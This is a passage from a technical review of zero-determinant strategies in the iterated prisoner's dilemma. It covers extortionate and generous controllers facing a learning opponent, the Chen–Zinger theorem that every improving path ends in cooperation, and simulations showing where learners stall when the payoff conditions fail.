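Against a permanent defector, the extortionate and fair controllers lose nothing in the long run, because they never cooperate after mutual defection. The generous controller loses 0.22 points per round. This loss increases with the slope of the generous line, approaching half a point per round as the slope grows without limit.

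The tit-for-tat row shows what the generous controller gains by accepting this loss. Against the extortioner, a tit-for-tat player soon ends up in mutual defection, and the pair never leaves it. The generous controller sometimes cooperates after mutual defection, and the tit-for-tat player copies this in the next round. Once both cooperate in the same round, they keep cooperating from then on. With the fair controller, the pair stays in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, whichever it reaches first, and that depends on the opening moves and on chance.

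A controller can get most of this benefit while giving up little. With κ = 3, χ = 1.1 and φ = 0.1, its strategy is (1, 0.48, 0.53, 0.02). Mutual cooperation is still at the top of the payoff line, and the learner gains 1.85 by moving there. Against a permanent defector, the controller loses less than 0.04 per round. However, the strategy is slow to end mutual defection, because it cooperates after such a round only one time in fifty.

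In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) matched 204 strategies against one another with the conventional payoffs. The results give a rough idea of how these losses add up over many kinds of partner. Three extortionate strategies, with slopes of 2, 3 and 4, outscored their opponents in about 86% of matches but finished in places 200 to 202, averaging about 1.82 points per round. About two-thirds of their rounds ended in mutual defection. A generous zero-determinant strategy outscored none of its opponents but finished 31st, with 2.72 points per round. Many entrants could react to an opponent, but they were ready-made programs rather than learners gradually improving against one fixed controller, so the ranking is weak evidence of what extortion earns from such a learner. It does show that extortion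 is a poor choice for a controller that cannot tell whom it will meet.

### Why results about evolving populations answer a different question

Much of the research that followed Press and Dyson's paper examined which strategies survive in a population whose members copy successful strategies, and found that extortion is unstable and generosity does well. Chen and Zinger point out that this set-up differs from Press and Dyson's, so the finding need not contradict the claim that extortion works against a learner. In Press and Dyson's model, one player's strategy is fixed and only that player's score against the learner matters. In a population, every player can change, and a strategy's success also depends on how it does against copies of itself.

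Two extortioners earn only the baseline P = 1 against each other, so everyone in a population of slope-3 extortioners earns 1. A single newcomer that always cooperates earns 1.91. An extortioner earns 3.73 against the newcomer, but in a large population extortioners mostly meet each other, so their average payoff stays close to 1 and the cooperator's strategy spreads.

Adami and Hintze (2012) used this reasoning in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* to show that no extortionate strategy with a finite slope is evolutionarily stable, meaning able to resist a rare newcomer with a different strategy. They also tested an equalizer that holds every opponent to 2 points per round. The equalizer earns 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it wins every match between them in the long run. But win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 against itself,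 while the equalizer earns only 2 against itself. In their calculations, win-stay, lose-shift drove the equalizer to extinction from every starting mixture they tried.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) argues that extortion can still help a population reach cooperation. An extortioner earns the same as a defector in a population of defectors, so extortion can spread there by chance. Cooperative strategies that could not have become established among defectors can then replace it. When Hilbe and colleagues removed strategies close to extortion from the possible mutants in the simulations of *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, average payoffs fell at every population size they tried. In their equations for a large population of players that enforce upward lines, the slope stays constant and the baseline κ rises until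 it reaches R, so the population becomes generous. By contrast, a lone controller's baseline stays where the controller set it.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how generous a strategy can be and still be robust, meaning that selection never favours its replacement by a mutant. They studied the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up some payoff to give the other player a larger benefit. When selection is weak, the robust zero-determinant strategies in a population of N players are those with baseline R and a slope above 1 but no greater than (2N − 1)/(N + 1). (Stewart and Plotkin write the slope the other way up, as 1/χ.) The limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 in large populations. When mutants could have any memory-one strategy, the simulated populations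 spent over 100 times longer near these robust strategies than chance would predict, except when the population was very small.

That limit on the slope is a condition for surviving among competitors. A lone controller facing a learner has none, and mutual cooperation is also the highest point on a generous line with slope 3. A population can also reach cooperation without any player keeping a fixed strategy. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated populations of 1,000 players in which about one in a hundred adopted a random new strategy at each step. These populations reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested, while populations of 100 often remained at low payoffs.

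The population model closest to a controller facing a learner has two separate populations. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts playing against symbionts, organisms that live inside them. Hosts never play each other, so extortionate hosts don't suffer from meeting other extortionate hosts. When both sides evolved at similar speeds, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts came to extort them, the symbionts cooperated, and the hosts received on average more than 90% of the surplus over mutual defection.

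The slower side has to remain slow, because once its partner cooperates, it could earn more by defecting. With the conventional payoffs, a slope-3 extortioner whose partner always cooperates earns 3.73 per round but could earn 5 by always defecting. A generous controller has even more to gain, since it earns only 3. If either switched to defection, a partner that was still learning would soon start to defect as well.

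## The proof that every improving path ends in cooperation

Press and Dyson left premise 5 as a conjecture. They conjectured that at least one path to the maximum always exists along which the learner's payoff keeps rising. In the ten successful runs described earlier, the controller was an extortioner with slope 5. They varied how easily the learner could change each probability because a learner that takes small steps has no unique steepest direction.

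The controller cannot rely on the existence of one good path, because from most starting points many different small changes raise the learner's payoff, and the controller does not know which of them the learner will make. If some improving paths led to mutual cooperation and others stopped at a lower payoff, the controller's score would depend on the learner's habits. Chen and Zinger point out that the controller should then commit to its strategy only if it had reason to expect a good path, and should otherwise keep watching the learner and change strategy when necessary. They therefore went beyond the conjecture and proved that every improving path ends in mutual cooperation.

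### Adapting paths and the theorem

Write **q**(t) for the learner's strategy at time t. An adapting path is a smooth curve **q**(t), running from time 0 to some finite time τ, that meets two conditions:

1. The learner's payoff is higher at every later time than at every earlier time.
2. No longer smooth curve with rising payoff follows the same route and then continues beyond its end.

The learner need not take the steepest route, and it may lower one of its probabilities for a while if changes in the others more than make up for it. The second condition rules out stopping too early, and the finite end time rules out slowing towards a standstill.

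Chen and Zinger's theorem applies to games with S < P < R < T and 2P < S + T < 2R, and to any controller with an upward-sloping ZD strategy. An adapting path then always exists, and every adapting path ends at a strategy with

- $q_{CC}=1$, if the controller has $p_{CC}=1$;
- $q_{CC}=q_{CD}=1$, if the controller has $p_{CC}<1$.

At these end points, both players receive the highest payoffs on the controller's line. This outcome is mutual cooperation only if the controller is fair or generous.

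A single number shows whether a game meets the condition on S + T:

$$\theta=\frac{S+T-2P}{R-P}.$$

The theorem requires θ to lie strictly between 0 and 2, where θ/2 is the turn-taking payoff's distance above P as a fraction of the distance from P to R. With the conventional payoffs, the turn-taking payoff, (S + T)/2, is 2.5. This is three-quarters of the way from P = 1 to R = 3, so θ is 1.5.

The donation game always meets the condition. With a cost c and a larger benefit b, its payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. So S + T = b − c, which is more than 2P = 0 and less than 2R = 2(b − c). The value of θ is 1 for any such b and c, which is the middle of the allowed range.

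### Why more cooperation never costs the learner anything

The proof uses the four partial derivatives of the learner's payoff. Each is the rate at which the payoff changes when the learner raises one of its four probabilities and leaves the other three alone. On an upward line the two players' payoffs rise and fall together, so it is enough to find the signs of the partial derivatives of the controller's payoff.

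That payoff is a ratio of two determinants, each of them linear in every one of the learner's probabilities. Differentiating a ratio like this usually gives a messy quadratic expression whose sign is hard to determine. Chen and Zinger found that here it splits into factors:

$$\frac{\partial \pi_X}{\partial q_i}=\frac{C\,A_i\,B_i}{D^2}.$$

D is the denominator of the payoff formula, $D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf 1)$. C depends only on the payoffs and the controller's strategy. In units where P = 0 and R = 1, C equals $1-p_{CD}-(1-p_{CC})S+p_{DD}(1-S)$, which is positive because S is negative in these units and $p_{CD}$ is below 1. Neither $A_i$ nor $B_i$ contains $q_i$, and both are linear in each of the learner's other three probabilities.

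With suitable signs, $A_i/D$ is the share of rounds that end in the outcome to which $q_i$ applies. The remaining factor, $CB_i/D$, is the controller's total gain over all later rounds if the learner cooperates once after that outcome instead of defecting. Dividing this gain by χ gives the learner's own gain. The next table shows these values for the generous controller (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) and a learner that tosses a coin every round, with the conventional payoffs.

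| Last outcome, controller's move first | Learner's probability | Share of rounds | Learner's gain from cooperating once | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | $q_{CC}$ | 0.294 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| **CD** | $q_{DC}$ | 0.294 | 1.29 | 0.38 |
| **DC** | $q_{CD}$ | 0.206 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| **DD** | $q_{DD}$ | 0.206 | 1.35 | 0.28 |

After CC, for example, the controller always cooperates, so the learner gives up 2 points in the next round by cooperating too. It then gains 2.88 points from the controller's later replies, which leaves it 0.88 points ahead. All four slopes are positive, so this learner can improve by raising any of its probabilities.

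To cover every learner, Chen and Zinger use the linearity of the factors. The learner's other three probabilities form a cube, and a function that is linear in each of them separately is, at any point of the cube, a weighted average of its values at the eight corners. If it is non-negative at the corners, it is non-negative everywhere. At a corner each probability is 0 or 1, which makes the factors short enough to read. Two factors for each of four probabilities make 64 corner values in all. These are the sixteen for $q_{DD}$, the learner's reply to mutual defection:

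| $(q_{CC},q_{CD},q_{DC})$ | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | $1-p_{CD}$ | $p_{DD}+\theta(1-p_{DD})$ |
| (0, 0, 1) | $(1-p_{CC})p_{CD}+(1-p_{CD})(1-p_{DC})$ | $p_{CD}+\theta(1-p_{DD})$ |
| (0, 1, 0) | $(1-p_{CD})p_{DC}$ | $p_{DC}+\theta(1-p_{DD})$ |
| (0, 1, 1) | $(1-p_{CC})p_{DC}$ | $p_{CD}+\theta(1-p_{DC})+(1+\theta)(p_{DC}-p_{DD})$ |
| (1, 0, 0) | $(1-p_{CC})(1-p_{CD})$ | $p_{DD}+\theta(1-p_{CC})$ |
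| (1, 0, 1) | $(1-p_{CC})(1-p_{DC})$ | $p_{CD}+\theta(1-p_{CC})$ |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | $1-p_{CD}+(2-\theta)p_{DD}$ |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | $1-(\theta-1)p_{DD}$ |

Every entry for factor A is zero or a sum of products of probabilities, so none can be negative. Factor B is where the payoffs come in. Most of its entries are safe if θ is positive, and the last two are safe if θ is below 2. One entry also needs $p_{DC}$ to be at least as large as $p_{DD}$, and some entries for the learner's other probabilities need $p_{CC}$ to be at least as large as $p_{CD}$. Both follow from the formulas for a ZD strategy:

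$$p_{DC}-p_{DD}=\phi\,[T-P+\chi(P-S)],\qquad p_{CC}-p_{CD}=\phi\,[R-S+\chi(T-R)].$$

Both right-hand sides are positive, so a controller on an upward line is more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after the learner defects, whatever the controller's own last move was.

Mirani and McAvoy divide the proof's requirements into four: these two inequalities, a non-negative C, and θ between 0 and 2. Upward-sloping ZD strategies satisfy the first three in every prisoner's dilemma, so only the last, a condition on S + T, can fail. The next section covers the games in which it does.

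So no slope is negative. Chen and Zinger also list every case in which a slope is zero, and find that at least one of the four slopes is positive wherever the learner's payoff does not depend on how play began. A learner whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore always improve, so no path can end at such a strategy.

These signs are specific to ZD controllers with upward lines. If the line slopes downward, the learner generally gains by cooperating less. Against a controller outside the ZD family, extra cooperation by the learner can lower the controller's payoff. One of Chen and Zinger's examples is the controller (1, 0, 0.1, 0) facing a learner that almost always cooperates. If the learner defects once after mutual cooperation, the controller loses 3 points in that round. It then defects against a cooperating learner for ten rounds on average, earning 2 extra points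 in each, for an average net gain of 17 points.

### Where the paths stop

The split into shares and gains also explains where learning stops. A learner cannot improve by raising a probability that is already 1, or one that applies to an outcome that never occurs. Apart from some special cases, cooperating once always brings a gain, so the learner stops improving only when it cooperates after every outcome that keeps recurring. From then on, the only possible outcomes are CC and DC.

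If $p_{CC}$ is below 1, the controller sometimes defects after mutual cooperation and later returns to cooperating, so CC and DC both recur and the learner needs $q_{CC}=q_{CD}=1$ to keep cooperating. If $p_{CC}$ is 1, two cooperating players never leave CC, so only $q_{CC}$ has to reach 1.

The remaining probabilities can end at any value. Against the generous controller, a learner with strategy (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) earns 3 per round, the same as an unconditional cooperator, although it would cooperate only half the time after a defection. Against Press and Dyson's slope-3 extortioner, (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) earns the maximum of 1.91. The learner has learned to cooperate with one particular controller. If that controller later changed its strategy, the learner's untested probabilities would start to affect play, and they might not favour cooperation.

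One special case shows why the definition of an adapting path requires more than a zero gradient. With the conventional payoffs and κ = 2.5, χ = 2 and φ = 2/15, the controller plays (14/15, 0, 1, 1/5). Suppose the learner plays (0, 0, 1, 0), cooperating only after it exploits the controller. The two players then take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5. CC and DD never occur, so $q_{CC}$ and $q_{DD}$ have no effect. The learner already cooperates after CD, and its gain from cooperating after DC is exactly zero. Changing any single probability therefore doesn't help the learner, although always cooperating would raise its average to 2.81.

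Raising $q_{CC}$ and $q_{CD}$ together increases the payoff, so an adapting path continues past this point. A learner that only follows the gradient would stay at this point if it started there. It could not reach the point from a start with $q_{CC}$ above 0, because the slopes are never negative and so gradient ascent never lowers a probability.

Chen and Zinger also deal with strategies for which D is zero and the payoff depends on how play began. For every controller, one of these is "repeat", (1, 1, 0, 0), in which the learner repeats its own last move. Against the generous controller, this learner earns 3 per round if it opened with cooperation and 1.89 if it opened with defection. If the learner that opened with defection raises $q_{DD}$ from 0 to any positive number, however small, it will eventually cooperate once and then never stop, so its long-run payoff jumps from 1.89 to 3. Chen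 and Zinger show that such jumps do not keep the learner from reaching the best pattern, because either play has already settled into it or raising one of the remaining probabilities moves play there.

### The same result for games that may end

*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) extends the theorem to games that continue after each round with probability λ < 1.

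The controller first needs a line to enforce. Steeper lines need a smaller λ, but there is a floor below which even the steepest upward line is out of reach. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, derived it for extortionate and generous strategies:

$$\lambda_c=\max\left(\frac{T-R}{T-P},\ \frac{P-S}{R-S}\right).$$

With the conventional payoffs the two fractions are 1/2 and 1/3, so λ must exceed 1/2, which means the game must last more than two rounds on average. In the donation game the lower bound on λ is c/b. Ichinose and Masuda conjectured that this bound is the same for all ZD strategies, and Miyagawa and colleagues use it for every upward line.

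Just above the floor, the controller can choose only very steep lines. For the conventional payoffs, Ichinose and Masuda's formula for the smallest available slope gives the following values. The last column combines these slopes with the learner's gain under a generous strategy, 10/(1 + 4χ).

| λ | Average length of game, in rounds | Smallest slope | Learner's largest gain per round from full cooperation, generous controller |
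|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 | 1.96 |

In a short game, a controller can therefore still put mutual cooperation at the top of the payoff line, but it can offer the learner only a small reward for reaching it.

Discounting also makes the first move matter. Ichinose and Masuda show that a generous controller must open with cooperation and an extortionate one with defection. The learner now has a fifth probability to adjust, its chance $q_0$ of cooperating in the first round. Miyagawa and colleagues find that the slopes for the other four are still never negative, but the slope for $q_0$ can be, so at some strategies the learner gains by lowering $q_0$.

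The path still ends in cooperation after this detour. Whatever happens to $q_0$, raising the other four probabilities never lowers the learner's payoff. Miyagawa and colleagues identify the strategies at which those four can no longer improve. At each of them the slope for $q_0$ is positive, so the learner raises its opening probability to 1. Against a generous controller, the path ends with $q_0=q_{CC}=1$ and both players cooperate from the first round. If the controller may open with defection or break off mutual cooperation, $q_{CD}$ has to reach 1 as well. Discounting also removes the jumps, because D is positive for every learner strategy when λ is below 1.

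Miyagawa and colleagues define an adapting path as a sequence of separate steps of any size. Taken literally, this definition makes part of the result automatic, because a learner that can jump to any better strategy can stop only at the global maximum. The part of their proof about slopes is more informative, because it also applies to a learner that makes small changes.

They checked the result with gradient ascent in twelve settings, each with 100 random starting strategies. They used three games, with θ = 0.1, 1 and 1.9, which span nearly the whole allowed range, and values of λ from just above its lower bound to 0.99. The endpoint of every run matched the theorem. In one example with θ = 1.9, where taking turns is almost as good as mutual cooperation, the learner's opening probability fell before rising to 1.

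One run with λ = 0.99 finished after 247 steps, while another in the same game, with λ = 0.34 and a floor of 1/3, took 9,841. The two runs also differed in the controller's strategy and the learner's starting point, so λ may not account for the whole difference.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee for premise 5 holds under the following conditions.

- The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S and 2P < S + T < 2R, and both players face the same payoffs.

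- The controller plays an exact ZD strategy with χ ≥ 1 and φ > 0, and never changes it. Chen and Zinger give an equation that every ZD strategy satisfies, which in the notation used here is $p_{CD}+p_{DC}=1+2p_{DD}-\theta(1-p_{CC}+p_{DD})$. For the generous example both sides equal 1.1. Small errors can break it. A tit-for-tat controller that makes the opposite move by mistake in 1% of rounds in effect plays (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01). With the conventional payoffs the left side is then 1 and the right side 0.99, so the theorem no longer applies. In the donation game both sides are still 1. The requirement that φ be positive excludes the controller that plays "repeat", against which the learner does best by always defecting.

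- The learner has a memory-one strategy and adjusts its four probabilities, or five if the opening move counts. The proof does not examine the slopes in the larger space that a learner with a longer memory searches.

- The learner judges each strategy by its true long-run payoff, or by its true expected discounted payoff in a game that may end. It does not estimate this from a limited number of rounds, and it cares about nothing else. Chen and Zinger mention a learner that instead maximises the ratio of its own payoff to the controller's. They note that their factorisation would help to analyse it, but they leave the question open.

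- The learner improves steadily, following an adapting path.

- The learner has as much time as it needs. An adapting path ends at a finite time by definition, but the theorem puts no upper limit on that time. It also gives no minimum for what the controller earns before the learner arrives.

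## Games and strategies where the learner stops at a worse outcome

Chen and Zinger's guarantee requires that S + T lie between 2P and 2R and that the controller play an exact ZD strategy. When Mirani and McAvoy dropped these requirements one at a time, some learners stopped at a local optimum in each case.

### How the simulations worked

The learner uses projected gradient ascent. At each step it computes the gradient of its exact long-run payoff with respect to its four probabilities, and moves by 0.01 times that gradient. If a probability would leave the range from 0 to 1, the learner sets it to the nearest limit. A run ends when a step changes the payoff by less than 10⁻¹⁵, roughly the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

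Each probability in the learner's starting strategy is drawn at random from an arcsine distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1. About 41% of values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1, compared with 20% under a uniform distribution. The percentages below are shares of starting points drawn this way, so the odds could be quite different for a learner whose starting strategy is chosen differently.

Mirani and McAvoy also prove that at least one of the learner's four probabilities ends at 0 or 1, unless the controller is an equalizer or plays "repeat". If the controller's four probabilities are chosen at random, the learner almost surely ends up always cooperating, always defecting, or playing a strategy in which all four probabilities are 0 or 1. This result holds for every symmetric game with two players and two actions.

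### What the two payoff limits do

A tit-for-tat controller gives a simple picture of both limits on S + T. Suppose the learner cooperates with the same probability c after every outcome. Its long-run payoff is then

$$P+(R-P)\,[\theta c+(1-\theta)c^2],$$

where θ = (S + T − 2P)/(R − P), as before. The slope of this curve is proportional to θ at c = 0 and to 2 − θ at c = 1. If θ is negative, a learner that always defects loses by cooperating a little. If θ is above 2, a learner that always cooperates gains by defecting a little. The next table compares the conventional payoffs with the two games that Mirani and McAvoy studied most closely.

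| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | θ | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.25 | 2.69 | 3.00 |
| (4, 0, 5, 3) | −1 | 3.00 | 2.88 | 3.00 | 3.38 | 4.00 |
| (2, −1, 7, 0) | 3 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

The second row has a valley at c = 0.25, and a learner that starts to the left of it ends up defecting. The third row has its peak at c = 0.75, so steady cooperation is no longer this learner's best option.

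### When taking turns is worse than mutual defection

With payoffs (4, 0, 5, 3), mutual defection pays 3 per round, while taking turns defecting pays an average of only 2.5. This is still a prisoner's dilemma by the usual definition, which requires only T > R > P > S and 2R > S + T. Press and Dyson use that definition, as do Miyagawa et al. and Knight et al. for the repeated game. The theorem therefore does not cover some of the prisoner's dilemmas for which Press and Dyson introduced ZD strategies.

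Mirani and McAvoy tested 100 upward-sloping ZD strategies in this game, all with baseline P. They used slopes from 1 to 20, with five values of φ for each slope, and ran every strategy against 100 random learners. Against every strategy, some learners ended in mutual defection, about 15% of runs on average, but more reached the best end point.

Only five of these 100 controllers were fair. The other 95 were extortionate, so even their successful runs fell short of mutual cooperation. Mirani and McAvoy separately examined other fair strategies, including (1, 0.85, 0.15, 0), for which mutual cooperation is the highest point on the line of payoffs it enforces. Learners facing this strategy ended in either mutual cooperation, where each player gets 4 points, or mutual defection, where each gets 3.

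Press and Dyson's formula for the learner's first cooperative move explains why no controller in this group escaped. When the baseline is P, a learner that always defects and then cooperates once gains

$$\frac{(T-S)(S+T-2P)}{(P-S)+\chi(T-P)}.$$

Every factor except S + T − 2P is positive, so the sign depends only on whether taking turns yields more than mutual defection. Against a fair controller in this game, the learner gives up 3 points by cooperating once. It then gets, on average, one round of exploiting a cooperator, which yields 2 points more than mutual defection, so it loses 1 point overall. A steeper slope shrinks this loss but never turns it into a gain.

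A learner that starts at always-defect therefore has no rising path to follow, and Press and Dyson's conjecture that one always exists fails for part of the game as they defined it. (Mirani and McAvoy describe the conjecture as applying only when S + T lies between 2P and 2R.)

A controller with baseline P never cooperates after mutual defection, but a generous one sometimes does, which can remove the trap. For example, κ = 4, χ = 2 and φ = 0.05 give the strategy (1, 0.7, 0.45, 0.05). If the learner always defects, this controller cooperates in one round out of seven. After the learner exploits it, the controller cooperates again with probability 0.7, so a cooperative move by the learner at that point usually leads to mutual cooperation. Cooperating once in that situation gains the learner 0.29 points.

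Chen and Zinger's factors show that this learner gains by cooperating after mutual cooperation and after exploiting the controller, whatever its other probabilities are. It therefore cannot stop at any outcome short of mutual cooperation, provided its starting probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. Mirani and McAvoy did not test generous strategies in this game, so their 100 failures out of 100 do not show that every ZD strategy fails.

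With this protection, the controller earns 2.57 per round if the learner always defects, less than the 3 it would get by defecting too. The learner also gains only 0.71 in total by moving to full cooperation. No fair strategy can offer the same protection, because a fair controller never cooperates after mutual defection either.

### When taking turns is better than mutual cooperation

With payoffs (2, −1, 7, 0), two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3 each per round, while mutual cooperation gives each player 2. Mirani and McAvoy fixed the fair strategy (1, 0.12, 0.88, 0) and ran 100,000 learners against it. A fair strategy gives both players the same payoff, so one number describes the outcome at each end point.

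| Payoff to each player | What the learner does | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.79 | switches its move every round | 84,247 |
| 2.67 | defects after mutual cooperation, otherwise cooperates | 4,728 |
| 2.00 | keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation | 11,025 |

The learner in the top row cooperates every second round, whatever the controller does. The controller's near-copy of tit-for-tat usually does the opposite of the learner in each round, so the two players exploit each other in turn. They get 2.79 instead of 3 because the controller breaks this pattern about one time in eight. In the middle row, the rounds divide equally among mutual cooperation, exploitation by the learner and exploitation by the controller, which gives (2 + 7 − 1)/3 = 2.67.

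Mutual cooperation, in the bottom row, is the worst of the three end points for both players. About 11% of learners stopped there, and only because they failed to find something better, while 84% of runs reached the best available joint payoff. Premise 3, that the top of the line is mutual cooperation, is therefore false in this game, even for a fair controller.

In this game, unlike games where S + T is below 2R, the top of the line also depends on φ, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. If a fair controller cooperates with probability ε after being exploited and with probability 1 − ε after exploiting the learner, a learner that switches every round earns (3 + ε)/(1 + ε). This is 3 against tit-for-tat, where ε = 0. Once ε is greater than 0.2, it falls below 2.67 and the strategy in the middle row does better. The learner therefore needs to know φ as well as the slope of the controller's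 line to deduce its best reply.

Mirani and McAvoy repeated their survey of 100 strategies with baseline P in this game. They found two end points for 71 of the strategies, and about 8% of runs against those 71 stopped at the worse one. With payoffs (3, −1, 9, 0), 78 of the strategies had more than one end point, and about 15% of runs stopped at the worse outcome. These counts of strategies are probably too low because each strategy faced only 100 learners, and an end point that attracts 1% of learners has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

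Definitions that require 2R > S + T exclude payoffs like these, but a controller in a real interaction may not know whether the payoffs meet that condition.

### Controllers that do not enforce a line

For the third test, Mirani and McAvoy went back to the conventional payoffs, which meet the theorem's condition, and let the controller use memory-one strategies outside the ZD family. They sampled 1,000 such controllers and found only one end point for most of them, and never more than three. When a controller had several, the worse end points tended to attract more learners than in the earlier tests and to lie further below the best one. Two controllers, each paired with 100,000 learners, are severe examples.

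| Controller's strategy | Learner ends up | Learner's payoff | Controller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015) | always defecting | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| | always cooperating | 2.57 | 3.29 |
| (0.860, 0, 0.225, 0.252) | always defecting | 1.81 | 0.80 |
| | always cooperating | 1.85 | 3.77 |
| | playing win-stay, lose-shift | 1.87 | 2.83 |

Against the first controller, about 61% of learners ended up always defecting, which lowered their own payoff by 1.51 points per round and the controller's by 2.30. Like the grudge-holder from the start of the report, this controller almost always continues mutual cooperation but almost never restores it after it breaks down.

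With the second controller, the learner does nearly as well at any of the three end points, so it loses little by stopping at the wrong one. But the controller's payoff ranges from 0.80 to 3.77, and about 44% of learners stopped where it is 0.80. The two players' payoffs can also move in opposite directions, which could not happen if they lay on an upward-sloping line. When the learner moves from always cooperating to its best reply, it gains 0.02 points and the controller loses 0.94.

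Neither controller is close to being a ZD strategy. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, point out that the equation for ZD strategies from the previous section describes a flat slice through the four-dimensional cube of memory-one strategies. With the conventional payoffs, it becomes

$$p_{DD}=1-3p_{CC}+2(p_{CD}+p_{DC}).$$

Given their first three probabilities, the two controllers would be ZD strategies only if $p_{DD}$ were −1.95 and −1.13 respectively, which is impossible. These examples therefore show that the theorem does not extend to memory-one strategies in general, but they provide little evidence about controllers that deviate only slightly from a ZD strategy.

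### A controller that misjudges the payoffs

The position of the slice depends on the payoffs, so a controller that is wrong about them may not be playing a ZD strategy at all. Suppose it assumes the conventional payoffs and plays the generous strategy (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), but it is wrong only about mutual defection, which pays 2.2 instead of 1. Then S + T = 5 still lies between 2P = 4.4 and 2R = 6, so a correct ZD strategy would come with the full guarantee. With the same κ, χ and φ, that strategy is (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.08), which differs only in the last probability because only the formula for $p_{DD}$ contains P.

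The next table gives the learner's payoff in the true game when it cooperates with the same probability c after every outcome.

| Controller's strategy | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.08) | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.62 | 2.72 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| Mistaken: (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) | 2.82 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 3.00 |

The mistaken controller cooperates too often after mutual defection. This raises the learner's reward for always defecting and creates a valley near c = 0.3, so always-defect becomes a local optimum even for a learner that can adjust all four probabilities separately. At that optimum the learner earns 2.82, close to the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, while the controller earns 1.71. With the controller's other three probabilities fixed, the local optimum appears once $p_{DD}$ is greater than about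 0.16, twice its correct value. An error of about 0.1 in one probability can therefore remove the guarantee.

Much smaller errors should do no harm to some strategies, although neither Mirani and McAvoy nor Chen and colleagues prove anything about strategies that are close to ZD but not exactly ZD. Against the generous strategy (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) with the conventional payoffs, the learner's gain from cooperating once is always at least some fixed positive amount, whatever the learner's strategy. These gains vary continuously with the controller's probabilities, so a small enough change leaves them all positive, and the learner still ends up always cooperating. A controller would have to calculate how large an error is permitted for its own strategy and payoffs.

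A controller that misjudges the benefit b or the cost c stays on the slice, because the slice's position depends only on θ, which is 1 in every donation game. It still enforces a line, but the line may have the wrong slope.

For example, a controller that expects b = 3 and c = 1 could choose the generous strategy (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2), which has slope 2 in that game. If b is really 1.4, the same strategy is an equalizer, and the learner cannot gain by changing its behaviour. If b is 1.2, the line has slope −3.4. A learner facing this controller then earns 0.34 by always defecting and only 0.20 by always cooperating, so it has an incentive to defect. Chen and colleagues show that equalizers always form the boundary between upward and downward lines. A controller that is unsure of the payoffs should therefore choose a strategy well away from that boundary, which again favours slopes close to 1.

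### Enforcing inequalities instead of a line

A controller can also confine the two payoffs to a region with straight edges instead of an exact line. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hao, Li and Zhou, 2018) shows how to do this, for instance by capping the learner's payoff or by ensuring that the controller never earns less than the learner.

Their method starts from the same fact as Ueda's argument: in the long run, the changes in the controller's probability of cooperating average zero. In terms of the long-run shares $v$ of the four outcomes, this means

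$$(1-p_{CC})v_{CC}+(1-p_{CD})v_{CD}=p_{DC}v_{DC}+p_{DD}v_{DD}.$$

Substituting this equation into the inequality the controller is meant to enforce eliminates $v_{CD}$ and leaves a weighted sum of the other three shares. Shares are never negative, so the inequality holds for every learner if the controller's probabilities give all three weights the required sign.

Hao and colleagues call a strategy cooperation-enforcing if $p_{CC}=1$ and the controller's shortfall from R is at most χ times the learner's, for some χ of at least 1. With the conventional payoffs, their method gives two conditions:

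$$p_{DC}\le\frac{2+3\chi}{3+2\chi}(1-p_{CD}),\qquad p_{DD}\le\frac{2(\chi-1)}{3+2\chi}(1-p_{CD}).$$

If both conditions hold with equality, the strategy is the generous ZD strategy with slope χ (or a fair one if χ = 1). All the others in this family are less forgiving. The conditions set a maximum for how readily the controller may return to cooperation after defecting, but no minimum.

Hao and colleagues argue that full cooperation is the learner's only best response to such a controller. They conclude that a controller can "control the evolutionary route of the game" when its opponent is rational and self-optimising. This conclusion assumes that the learner reaches its best response, but their argument only identifies what that response is.

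The grudge-holder (1, 0, 0.05, 0.05) is a counterexample to the second statement. For χ = 2, the two conditions require $p_{DC}$ to be at most 8/7 and $p_{DD}$ to be at most 2/7, and it meets both. Yet, as the first section showed, a learner that starts by cooperating half the time and adjusts that rate in small steps ends up always defecting against it. Mirani and McAvoy's two controllers illustrate the same general point about memory-one strategies, but their $p_{CC}$ is below 1, so they are not cooperation-enforcing in this sense.

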